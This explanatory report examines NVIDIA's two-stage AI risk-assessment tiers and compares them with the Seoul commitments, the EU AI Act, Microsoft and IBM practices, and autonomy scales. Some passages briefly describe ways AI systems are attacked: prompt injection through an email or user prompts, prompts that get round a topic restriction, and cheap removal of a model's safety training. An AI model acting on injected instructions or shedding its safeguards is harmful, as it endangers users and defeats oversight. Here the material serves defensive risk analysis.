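# Two-stage risk assessment of AI systems by capability, use case and autonomy

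## What a two-stage risk assessment is

A two-stage risk assessment is a way for an organisation to divide its safety effort among many products. In the first stage, the preliminary assessment, staff answer a few questions about a product and place it in a risk tier, a category with set requirements such as documentation or a committee's approval. In the second stage, the detailed assessment, specialists take each product selected in the first stage, list the ways it could cause harm, score them, choose safeguards and estimate the remaining risk.

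A two-stage assessment is useful when an organization has too many AI systems to examine each one fully. Suppose a company has 300 AI products and a proper examination of one takes a specialist six weeks. Examining them all would take about forty specialists a year, and many of the products would change before they finished. If a short screening can pick out the thirty that most need examining, four specialists can examine those in a year.

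The chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes its own AI models, for uses as varied as driving, finance and biology. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe the company's two-stage scheme. They consider it infeasible to prescribe a control for every risk and enforce it across so many different models. Engineering teams therefore choose their own controls, and the company adds oversight as the risk rises.

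### One system followed through both stages

NVIDIA's preliminary assessment sorts products by risk, based on what they can do, where people will use them and how far they act on their own. Simkin and colleagues illustrate this with object detection, software that finds and labels things in an image. A detector that monitors stock in a shop under human supervision is relatively low risk. The same type of detector ranks higher in a hospital, where it spots surgical instruments and a mistake can injure a patient. A detector that watches a shop's entrance ranks higher if it is fully autonomous than if a person supervises it.

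Suppose the retailer in the shop entrance example wants a camera that counts the people inside and automatically locks the door when the shop is full. Object detection and retail both belong in the lowest of NVIDIA's five tiers, MR1, but an agent that acts without a user's approval belongs in the highest, MR5. The highest of these ratings applies to the whole system. It might take ten minutes to establish that the door controller therefore needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee.

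The detailed assessment takes much longer. The team first writes down the conditions in which the controller is supposed to work: one doorway, indoor lighting, and customers of every height, including some with prams or wheelchairs. Engineers call this the operational design domain, and the team uses it to decide what to test. The team then identifies hazards, such as the camera miscounting and locking the door while people are trying to leave. It scores this hazard by how often it would happen, how suddenly, for how long, and whether anyone would notice. Next, the team looks for controls. A push bar that opens the door from the inside, whatever the software does, cuts the duration to seconds, and a daily comparison with a hand count makes miscounting easier to spot. The team scores the hazard again with both controls in place, and the committee judges whether it can accept the remaining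 risk.

### What a sorting error costs

The first stage can rate a product's risk too high or too low. If it rates a harmless product too high, specialists spend weeks on it, its launch is delayed and another product waits longer for review. The door controller may be an example. NVIDIA's rules put it in MR5 along with frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence, but a controller fitted with a push bar hardly seems as risky.

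If the first stage rates a dangerous product too low, the product can reach customers before anyone has listed its hazards. In NVIDIA's two lowest tiers, the engineering team only has to document its evaluation results. Under-rating is also harder to catch than over-rating, which specialists soon notice when they assess the product and find few hazards. An under-rated product skips that assessment, so the company learns of the mistake from a periodic review or, failing that, an incident.

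A little arithmetic shows how far a first stage should lean towards caution. Let *p* be the chance that a product is dangerous, *L* the loss if it goes out unexamined, *e* the share of that loss that a detailed assessment would prevent, and *C* the cost of the assessment. The assessment is worth doing when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*.

If an assessment costs $50,000, a dangerous product does $10 million of damage and the assessment would prevent half of it, the break-even value of *p* is 1%. A company with those costs should examine a product that is 98% likely to be harmless, and most of its detailed assessments will find nothing serious. The numbers are made up, but the break-even value will be similarly low for any company whose possible losses are much larger than its review costs. Such a company still can't send every product on for detailed assessment, because it has a limited number of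 specialists, who do worse work on each product as their workload grows.

It is unknown how often NVIDIA's first stage rates risk too high or too low. Simkin and colleagues concede that a simplified method of sorting has "known challenges around reliability" and give no error rates. They believe their criteria track risk better than a common alternative, the amount of computing power used to train a model.

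### Models, systems and risk

Much of the detailed assessment depends on whether the product is a model or a system. A model is code plus learned parameters, without a user interface or other surrounding components. A system combines a model with everything else it needs to deliver a complete function, usually for a clear purpose. NVIDIA ships both, and treats the AI inside a robot or an automated vehicle as a system. Its models include downloadable model files and containers, which bundle a model with the software libraries it depends on.

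The web pages where people can try NVIDIA's models fall in between. They take an input and return an output, which makes a complete loop, but they have no defined purpose and cannot influence their surroundings. NVIDIA gives them a hybrid assessment. It records assumptions and limitations in the model card, a summary sheet that accompanies a model, and considers controls on the surrounding system, such as logging use and limiting the rate of requests.

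The distinction matters because it determines which safeguards the company can still use. The operator of a web service can block a prompt or cut off a user. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has to do most of its safety work before release. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer opportunities to reduce risk once a model has been downloaded, but they deny that models always carry more remaining risk than systems.

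A hazard here is a possible source of harm, such as a language model that produces disinformation when a user prompts it to. Its likelihood is how probable the harm is, and its severity is how bad it would be. NVIDIA adds a third factor, roughly how well people can foresee or detect the hazard, and combines the three into a score from 1 to 64.

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. In NVIDIA's template for recording an assessment, the disinformation hazard starts with a score of 49, which falls to 5 after the team blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and puts a hidden watermark in the output. These scores are examples to help engineers fill in the form, and Simkin and colleagues report no measurement behind them. The tier is based on inherent risk, so the software an automated vehicle uses to perceive the road stays in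 MR3 even if it has backups and never makes a mistake.

### Precedents in engineering and banking

Engineers and bankers were sorting risks into classes well before AI companies did. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that dates from 2011, carmakers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often vehicles are in the situation where it could occur and by how well the people involved could control it. Together these ratings determine a class from A to D, with the strictest development and testing requirements for D. In the same year, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to keep an inventory of their models, such as those used to price loans, and to check models more rigorously when more depends on them. Many banks do this by assigning models to tiers. The banking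 practice is closer to a preliminary assessment because it sorts a whole inventory, while the automotive classes grade the hazards of one vehicle function at a time.

NVIDIA's detailed assessment draws more on engineering. Simkin and colleagues organise it around the V-model, a development scheme in which every design step has a matching test step. They call risk assessment in safety and security "very mature", and think the hard part is extending those methods to other concerns, so that a team can compare, say, a risk of discrimination with a risk of injury.

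### The Seoul commitments

AI companies began publishing procedures for handling severe risks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea earlier that year. Governments also took up the idea, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* put "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for companies. Under this practice, companies assess the risks, set thresholds in advance and commit to specific measures for when a model reaches them.

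At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Under the governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each also agreed to assess its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. If no mitigation could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

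The deadline probably explains much of the rapid increase in published policies that followed. METR had three such policies to study in August 2024 and nine more by March 2025 (METR, 2025).

NVIDIA was a late signatory to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that new organisations joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit opened. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories, of which twelve had published a policy by December 2025, by METR's count. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

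The commitments do not call for two stages. They apply only to frontier models, and a company that makes a handful of those can examine every one. Most signatories therefore wrote policies about a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and said what they would do if a model acquired them. NVIDIA instead described a general procedure for sorting all its products and placed frontier models at the top.

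METR's comparison of the twelve policies found that nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger new safeguards, but that NVIDIA's does not. It also found that NVIDIA's policy has conditions for halting development but none for halting a deployment. The lack of thresholds is a gap between what NVIDIA signed and what it published, because thresholds were central to the Seoul text. Other signatories did poorly too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the published policies and scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. It also found that many relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

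### The status of NVIDIA's document

Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien wrote *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. A first version was public by March 2025, and a later one is marked "Applicable from August 2025". Simkin and colleagues promise regular reviews, but as of December 2026 the August 2025 version still appears to be current.

NVIDIA has since published other work on model risk that is easy to confuse with this assessment. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft issued joint guidance on open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes the guidance as providing a shared taxonomy, evaluations and controls. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports that further training made NVIDIA's Nemotron language models safer in four of the taxonomy's risk areas. The joint guidance is for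 businesses that deploy open-weight models and does not replace NVIDIA's procedure for sorting its own products.

In the August 2025 text, Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development and that its framework could handle them if they emerged. The first claim seems less accurate now. In March 2026 NVIDIA launched a coalition with Mistral AI, Perplexity and other companies to build open, "frontier-level" models (NVIDIA, 2026). On 1 December it advertised "frontier accuracy" for Nemotron 4 Super, a model due in early 2027.

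Whether this contradicts the earlier statement depends on the definition. The Seoul commitments define a frontier model as one that can "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, while NVIDIA's own definition requires a model to exceed them. A model that only matched the best would therefore be a frontier model under the commitments NVIDIA signed, but not under the document it wrote to fulfil them. Legislators have defined the term in other ways. "Frontier accuracy" on some tasks is also a marketing phrase, and doesn't amount to a claim to lead in general ability. In practice the narrow definition may matter less than it seems, because the preliminary assessment assigns MR5 to any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities, whether or not it outperforms its rivals. A general-purpose model could therefore receive that rating while trailing well behind the leaders.

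## Rating a system by what it can do and where it is used

Two of the three criteria in NVIDIA's preliminary assessment are what a product can do and which industry it is for. The third, autonomy, has a row of its own. Simkin and colleagues give these examples for each rating and call the list non-exhaustive:

| Rating | Capability | Use case |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Object detection; clustering (grouping similar items); recommendation engines; machine translation | Retail; entertainment; no intended industry |
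| MR2 | Image or speech synthesis; visual reasoning; text generation | Manufacturing; financial services; education; agriculture |
| MR3 | Molecule discovery; image manipulation | Healthcare; robotics; transportation; politics |
| MR4 | Biometric identification (recognising people by face, fingerprint or voice); a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Defence and security |
| MR5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | No entry |

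An assessor chooses the entries during the design phase, often before there is a working model. The assessor finds the listed capability closest to what the engineers are designing the model to do, then finds the closest industry in the same way. If several entries fit, it is sensible to choose the one with the highest rating, since that rating decides the tier. Products that match no entry are harder to rate. For example, software that forecasts demand on a power grid belongs to none of the listed industries. An assessor could argue for MR2, because a power station resembles a factory, or for MR3, because a blackout can endanger as many people as a transport failure. Simkin and colleagues give no rule for such cases.

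They don't explain the order of the capabilities either. The order seems to follow how much harm each ability could do in the wrong hands. Image manipulation ranks above image synthesis, presumably because a doctored photograph can harm the real person it shows, and a model that discovers drugs can also discover poisons. The ratings depend on the kind of task and not on how well the model performs it, so a poor face-recognition model gets MR4 while an excellent translator gets MR1.

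The highest rating for a use case is MR4. A system that selects targets for an air force would get MR4 for its use, which requires a business unit leader's approval. It would go to an independent committee only if its capabilities or autonomy were rated MR5.

### When capabilities become "undefined"

The step from MR4 to MR5 depends on whether a system's capabilities are "distinct" or "undefined". Simkin and colleagues define neither word, but they explain why frontier models are hard to assess. The operational design domain of such a model is open-ended, meaning nobody can specify in advance the conditions in which it will work or build tests that cover them.

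An assessor can ask whether the team could list everything the product does. A vision package for warehouses might read labels, count pallets, spot spills, track forklifts and check that staff are wearing helmets. Its engineers know what these abilities are and can set a pass mark for each. With a general language model, the user chooses the task by typing a request, so the developer may test ten thousand tasks and still miss one that somebody tries on the first day.

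NVIDIA lets a team lower a model's rating from MR5 to MR4 by evaluating it in a well-defined domain and then technically restricting it to the conditions of the evaluation. The model is as powerful as before, but it can now do only a fixed set of things for a user.

How firmly a general model must be restricted to one use is a matter of judgement. An insurer might instruct the model to discuss only claims, but users might write prompts that get around the instruction. Software that accepts only a claim form and returns only a category would be much harder to bypass. Simkin and colleagues ask for a technical restriction, and the instruction alone probably shouldn't count as one.

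"Wide variety" also has no numerical threshold, so assessors could give the warehouse package very different ratings. It gets MR4 if its five abilities are enough. If they are too few, the assessor uses the individual entries instead, where object detection is MR1.

### Designed and discovered abilities

Simkin and colleagues define a model's capabilities as what it is "designed to do". For a narrow model, that is close to what it can do. For example, a detector trained on pictures of shelves finds objects on shelves. But training a language model doesn't produce a list of its abilities. NVIDIA describes its Nemotron 3 Ultra language model as generating text by predicting the next word from the context. No engineer could work out from that description which questions about chemistry or computer security the model will be able to answer, so people have to test it.

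Suppose a team builds a model to summarise chemistry papers. It gets a capability rating of MR2 because its designers intend it to generate text. Months later, a tester finds that it can also propose ways of making toxic compounds. The original rating still looks correct because the design hasn't changed, but the model is more dangerous than its raters thought.

Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA recognize that a model can have abilities its developers did not intend, and they suggest adapting ARC, a benchmark of reasoning questions, to detect them. They also suggest repurposing MoleculeNet, a chemistry benchmark, to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds, and adapting a programming benchmark to look for malicious code.

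These tests come after the rating, as part of the detailed assessment that NVIDIA requires teams to complete only at MR4 and MR5. A model with a modest design but a dangerous ability that nobody planned could therefore miss the tests that would reveal it. Engineers do record evaluation results in every tier, and NVIDIA gives high priority to running Garak, its scanner for weaknesses in language models, before release. But Garak mainly tries known ways of making a model misbehave and doesn't search for unplanned abilities. A simple fix would be to rate capability twice, first from the design and again from test results once the model exists, and to keep the higher rating.

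Of the entries, text generation, at MR2, fits current models worst. It describes the form of the output, and text can be a birthday poem, a working program or a command to another piece of software. For example, NVIDIA gives the intended task of Nemotron 3 Ultra on one page as "Text generation, reasoning, and chat". On another, NVIDIA calls it a "frontier-scale general purpose" model, optimised for complex agentic workflows (jobs in which the model carries out many steps itself) and "high-stakes analytical workloads". NVIDIA also recommends it to developers for planning, code generation, supply-chain management and IT security.

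Those descriptions could support three different ratings. The intended task suggests MR2, the list of recommended jobs suggests MR4, and "general purpose" suggests MR5. An MR2 rating could exempt the model from the detailed assessment. MR5 seems right, and an assessor who reads to the last entry should choose it. NVIDIA could make underrating less likely by reserving "text generation" for models restricted to one kind of writing, such as product descriptions.

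### The same detector in a shop and in surgery

Two products built on the same model get the same capability rating, so NVIDIA also rates their use. When the object detector moves from monitoring stock in a shop to identifying instruments in surgery, its capability rating stays at MR1. But its use rating rises from MR1 for retail to MR3 for healthcare, so the product moves up two tiers, assuming its autonomy rating is no higher.

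If the detector misses one object in 500 wherever it is used, a shop with 5,000 items on its shelves will have about ten errors in its stock list, which somebody corrects at the next delivery. A surgical team that uses fifty instruments in each operation can expect the detector to miss one instrument in every ten operations, and a missed clamp may stay inside a patient. The industry label reflects this difference without any measurement of the detector's accuracy, which is an advantage at the design stage, when there may be nothing to measure.

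The use-case rating can also change after the model is finished, even if the code stays the same. If a team takes a product intended for transportation and offers it for defence, Simkin and colleagues move it from MR3 to MR4, and a business unit leader has to approve the new version before release.

MR3 still seems lenient for the surgical detector. At that level, engineers document their safeguards and evaluation results and review them periodically, but NVIDIA would require a completed detailed assessment only if the detector's capability or autonomy were rated higher.

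### What an industry label leaves out

A product's industry is a rough guide to the consequences of its mistakes. A hospital laundry that used the detector to count sheets would get MR3 for use, the same as the operating theatre. A supermarket that used it to flag customers who seemed to be pocketing goods would get MR1 for use, even though a false alarm could lead a guard to detain an innocent person.

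The industry label works least well for decisions about individuals. NVIDIA rates financial services MR2, which covers both a chatbot that gives a bank's opening hours and a model that turns down mortgage applicants. Education is also MR2, for both timetabling and exam marking. Employment has no entry, so a program that ranks job applicants might count as retail if it is for a chain of shops, or as having no intended industry if it is for employers of every kind. Both are MR1. If the assessor also treats the program as a recommendation engine, its capability is MR1 too, and it could get the same rating as software that suggests films.

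"No intended industry" is the oddest entry, because it gives the lowest rating to the products whose use the assessor knows least about. The low rating has some justification, since many models are building blocks, and a company that treated each one as if surgeons would rely on it would soon overwhelm its specialists. A model general enough to be dangerous for many purposes should also get MR4 or MR5 for its capabilities, whatever its industry.

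This defence doesn't cover narrow models with serious uses. If NVIDIA offers a detector for surgery, the use is rated MR3, but if it publishes the same detector without naming an industry, the use is rated MR1, even though a hospital supplier can download it and build the same product. A team could therefore lower its model's rating by leaving the purpose blank. It would be safer to rate such a model for the most serious use customers are likely to make of it, and allow a lower rating if the team can show that this use is impractical.

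Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, drew on workshops and interviews with more than 60 companies and found that most consider both intended and unintended uses when they assess an AI system. Many said they struggle to anticipate the risks of general-purpose models because these have so many possible uses. The companies were mainly members and contacts of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and are probably better at assessing AI risks than most.

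### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Unlike NVIDIA, which names industries, the European Union's AI Act names particular uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk under the Act. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when the product needs a safety check by an outside body. The second covers systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act.

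Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Working in one of these areas does not make a system high-risk. As the European Commission stresses, only the listed uses count, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. The difference from NVIDIA's ratings is plain in three areas:

| Area | Uses on the Act's high-risk list | NVIDIA's use-case rating |
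|---|---|---|
| Credit | Judging whether a person is creditworthy; producing a person's credit score | MR2, as financial services |
| Education | Deciding admission; evaluating learning; judging what level of education suits a person; detecting prohibited behaviour by students | MR2 |
| Employment | Recruiting or selecting people; managing working relationships | No entry |

The Commission's examples show that similar models at one bank can be classified differently. A model that scores people for consumer loans or mortgages is high-risk. Models are not high-risk if their main purpose is detecting financial fraud, if they value only the house securing a loan, or if they assess companies without evaluating anyone's personal finances. The same is true of a model that picks customers for a marketing offer, provided that it plays no part in judging their creditworthiness. NVIDIA would rate all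 of these models MR2 for use.

A list of uses also has awkward boundary cases. The Commission does not regard premium credit cards or holiday loans as essential services, so a system that handles only those applications falls outside the credit entry. Software that sets prices for health or life insurance is on the list, but software that sets prices for car insurance is not, even though a driver who cannot afford car insurance may lose a job as a result. Whoever writes a list has to draw such lines, and someone has to revisit them as new uses appear.

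A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only minor work. The provider has to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a task a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for would probably qualify. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" to an official would not count as narrow and procedural, because those labels are value judgements. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

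Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the European Commission's high-risk class. The Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, and it treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems. NVIDIA, by contrast, counts supervision in its autonomy rating. A company also can't avoid the Commission's high-risk class by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission looks at what the parts do together.

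The European Commission and NVIDIA take nearly opposite positions on products with no stated purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. The Commission looks at sales material and examples as well as the terms of service. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and that an exclusion in the small print may not keep their systems out of the high-risk class. A provider that advertised a chat service using NVIDIA's phrase "high-stakes analytical workloads" could have the same problem.

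None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. Six days before the first date, an amending law came into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

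The Commission's guidance is also provisional. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. As of early December, the draft still appears to be the current text. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

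The comparison with NVIDIA is limited because the Act defines a legal class with fixed duties, while NVIDIA decides how much internal review a product gets, often for a model that another company will build into something else. A low MR score doesn't exempt anyone from the law. But the Act shows that an assessor can ask about the decision a system affects without a long investigation, since "Does it help decide who gets a loan?" takes no longer to answer than "Is it for financial services?"

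### Questions that Microsoft and IBM researchers ask

Microsoft uses a similar screen. It trains employees, including salespeople, to watch for three kinds of use, listed in *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* as denial of consequential services, risk of harm and infringement of human rights. Employees report any such use they spot, and the company assesses the case and decides how to reduce the risk. The document's worked example is a customer who wanted a face-recognition system. The mortgage model and the program that ranks job applicants would both fall under denial of consequential services, whatever industry their makers had in mind, but the chatbot that gives opening hours would not.

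Microsoft asks product teams a longer set of questions in its impact assessment template. Teams describe each intended use, including who will use the system, where and for what purpose. They then complete a separate section for each use, starting with how the system will solve the intended problem, so they can't overlook a sensitive use because the product's other uses are harmless. Microsoft's guide to the form lists further topics, including the technology's readiness, the complexity of the task, the role of humans and the complexity of the setting.

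Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires teams to report sensitive uses to a central Office of Responsible AI and to check their systems against the definitions at least once a year. The office places specific limits on a second category, "restricted" uses. A third category, "unsupported" uses, includes foreseeable uses for which the team neither designed nor evaluated the system, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. NVIDIA's use-case ratings have no such category because they cover only the uses the developer intends. The weakness of Microsoft's approach is its broad categories. Almost any product carries some risk of harm, so much depends on an employee's judgment about when to report it.

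In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, IBM researchers Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) separate three things that NVIDIA's industry label combines. They define a "use case" as a domain such as hiring, a "use" as the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews, and the "context" as including who operates the system and who receives its output. If a company started sending its interview analysis to outsiders, for instance, new risks would arise even though the domain and the problem stayed the same.

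In the questionnaire, the project owner first describes the problem, the expected users and "the persons expected to be affected by the model". The next questions cover the model's role in any larger solution and the types of data it will receive. The sixth question is "Will input include content provided or created by people?"

Piorkowski and colleagues try the questions on a chatbot for visitors to a tourist attraction. Visitors will type their own questions and see the replies, and some of them may be malicious. The answers therefore identify prompt injection as a risk, meaning an attack in which a user words a request to make the model misbehave. NVIDIA's system would probably rate the chatbot MR1 for entertainment and MR2 for text generation. Those ratings are reasonable, but they don't identify what the team should look for.

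A data scientist then answers questions about the chosen model, such as whether its developer screened the training data for toxic content. The documentation often doesn't answer these questions. When it doesn't, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag the risk because there is no evidence against it, though they leave the final policy to each organisation. By the same reasoning, a model with no intended industry would not automatically be rated MR1.

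The questionnaire is a proposal developed with a small panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper. The panel worked out when each of five risks might apply and arrived at fourteen conditions. The visitor-centre chatbot is an illustration, not a trial with real project teams. The questions produce a list of possible risks for people to review, so a company that wanted tiers would have to add its own rule for turning answers into ratings.

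### Whether capability or use should come first

Piorkowski and colleagues argue that risk depends mainly on how a model is used. Inventing facts occasionally is a concern when a model summarises search results, but may not matter when it helps somebody brainstorm a short story. The same rate of false summaries could be harmless for film reviews but damaging for legal contracts. A rating based on the model alone would be too strict for the reviews or too lax for the contracts. Piorkowski and colleagues still consider the model, because its weaknesses carry over from one use to the next, but they think those weaknesses only become meaningful once somebody knows the use.

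Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give purpose a smaller role. They propose three tiers of access to AI systems, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system's purpose can raise its tier, but "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". A very powerful model offered as a teaching aid would still go into the tier for powerful models. They would measure capability with benchmark scores and, near the frontier, tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The computing power used in training would serve only as a rough minimum. They treat the seriousness of the domain as a separate question.

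Toh and Jain's strongest argument is about open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot hold them to the stated purpose or withdraw it from anyone who ignores that purpose. Safeguards may not last either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. A declared purpose is therefore weak protection for such models. Toh and Jain have not tested their tiers on real systems, and they are deciding who should have access to a model rather than which products a company should examine first, but the argument applies to both decisions.

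Whether use or capability is the better guide to risk depends largely on who controls the use. A company that sells a finished system for reading mammograms knows the purpose, can test for it and can write it into the contract, so use is the better guide. Capability is more informative when a company releases a general model for anyone to download, because the company knows little about what people will do with it. Capability is preferably measured on the finished model. NVIDIA does both kinds of business, which is a good reason to rate systems on both criteria and take the higher rating.

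That arrangement protects the company when one rating is too low and the other is about right. A general-purpose model with no intended industry still gets MR5 for its capabilities, and a simple detector in an operating theatre still gets MR3 for its use. It doesn't help with the program that ranks job applicants, which can get MR1 on both. To catch that error, the company would have to ask what the ranking decides.

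## Rating how far a system acts on its own

A program that ranks job applicants is less dangerous if a recruiter reads the ranking than if the program sends the rejection letters itself. NVIDIA's third criterion, level of autonomy, reflects that difference. Simkin and colleagues list one entry for each rating but define none of them. An assessor at a shop that handles customer complaints might read the entries like this:

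| Rating | NVIDIA's entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Inference API, with or without a user interface | An employee pastes in a complaint and gets back a draft reply |
| MR2 | Deterministic agent | The software translates each complaint, summarises it and files it, always in that order |
| MR3 | Non-deterministic agent | The model chooses whether to look up the order, check the returns policy or request a photograph |
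| MR4 | Autonomous agent with human oversight | The agent investigates the complaint, and an employee confirms any refund before the agent pays it |
| MR5 | Autonomous agent without user approval | The agent investigates the complaint and pays the refund itself |

An inference API is an online service that takes an input from other software and returns a model's output.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a guide for people who secure AI systems, has a similar scale with four levels and defines each one. At level 0, one request triggers one call to one model. At level 1, a request triggers several calls in a fixed order, as in NVIDIA's software for screening possible drug molecules. At level 2, a model chooses between routes at predetermined points. At level 3, the model can call any of its tools at any time, revise its plan and decide when to stop. Agents that operate a computer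 as a person would are at this level.

These levels measure how hard it is to work out in advance what a system might do. A system that makes three fixed choices between two routes has 2³ = 8 possible paths, and an engineer can check them all. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that the system reads. With eight paths, an engineer can find and block the ones that lead from the email to a payment. At level 3 that is rarely possible, so NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data on arrival and tracking where it spreads. If neither is possible, the last resort is to require a person's approval for every sensitive action.

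### Predictability and approval

The three lowest ratings in the autonomy row depend mainly on how predictable a system is, while the top two depend on whether a person supervises it. A system can be both predictable and unsupervised. The shop's door controller, for example, follows one fixed rule, which would make it a deterministic agent (MR2), but it gets MR5 because it acts without anyone's approval.

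An agent that plans freely but cannot act until a person approves also matches two entries, because it is non-deterministic (MR3) and has human oversight (MR4). "Oversight" is broader than "approval". If an agent works overnight and a manager reads its log the next morning, the agent has oversight but no approval, so an assessor could defend either MR4 or MR5.

Separate ratings for predictability and approval would be clearer. The first would show testers how much behaviour they have to cover, and the second would show whether a person can stop a mistake before it takes effect.

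NVIDIA's security guide also states that higher autonomy levels "do not inherently represent increasing risk", only less predictability. Simkin and colleagues raise the risk rating with each increase in autonomy. The two positions are compatible if the rating is used to decide how much review a product gets, because showing that an unpredictable system is safe takes more work.

### Scales based on users, tasks and drivers

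*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale entirely on the user's role. It illustrates the scale with one agent, keeping the model, tools, computer and user's request the same at every level. The user asks for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
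2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and consults the user about what to read. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or needs confirmation of an important step.
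5. **Observer.** The user can read the log and press an emergency stop, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, independently of how capable it is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

Toh and Jain rate a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 as part of their proposed access tiers. A system at 0 only responds to prompts. At 1 it uses tools within a single turn, with a person's confirmation, and at 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. At 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. A system is at 4 if it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. A rating of 3 or 4 moves a system towards the most restricted access tier even if its capabilities alone would not.

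The best-known scale of this kind is SAE J3016, a standard for cars from the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 for no driving automation to 5 for full automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. From level 3 up, the system performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level 3 system still needs a person who can take over when prompted. A level 4 system doesn't need one within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, and a level 5 system isn't limited to such a domain.

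Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that SAE's levels describe features, not vehicles, because a driver may not have a given feature switched on. The same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in a car park. AI agents also have features that users switch on and off, so it makes sense to rate each mode of an agent separately.

### One coding agent on every scale

How far Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, acts on its own depends heavily on its mode. By default, it asks for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can also turn off all of these requests or have another AI model judge the riskier actions for them. The ratings below are one interpretation of each scale, and the SAE row is only an analogy.

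| Scale | Default, with approval prompts | All prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's autonomy row (MR1–MR5) | MR3 or MR4 | MR5 |
| NVIDIA's security levels (0–3) | 3 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| Toh and Jain (0–4) | 2 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| SAE J3016 (0–5) | 2 | 3 |

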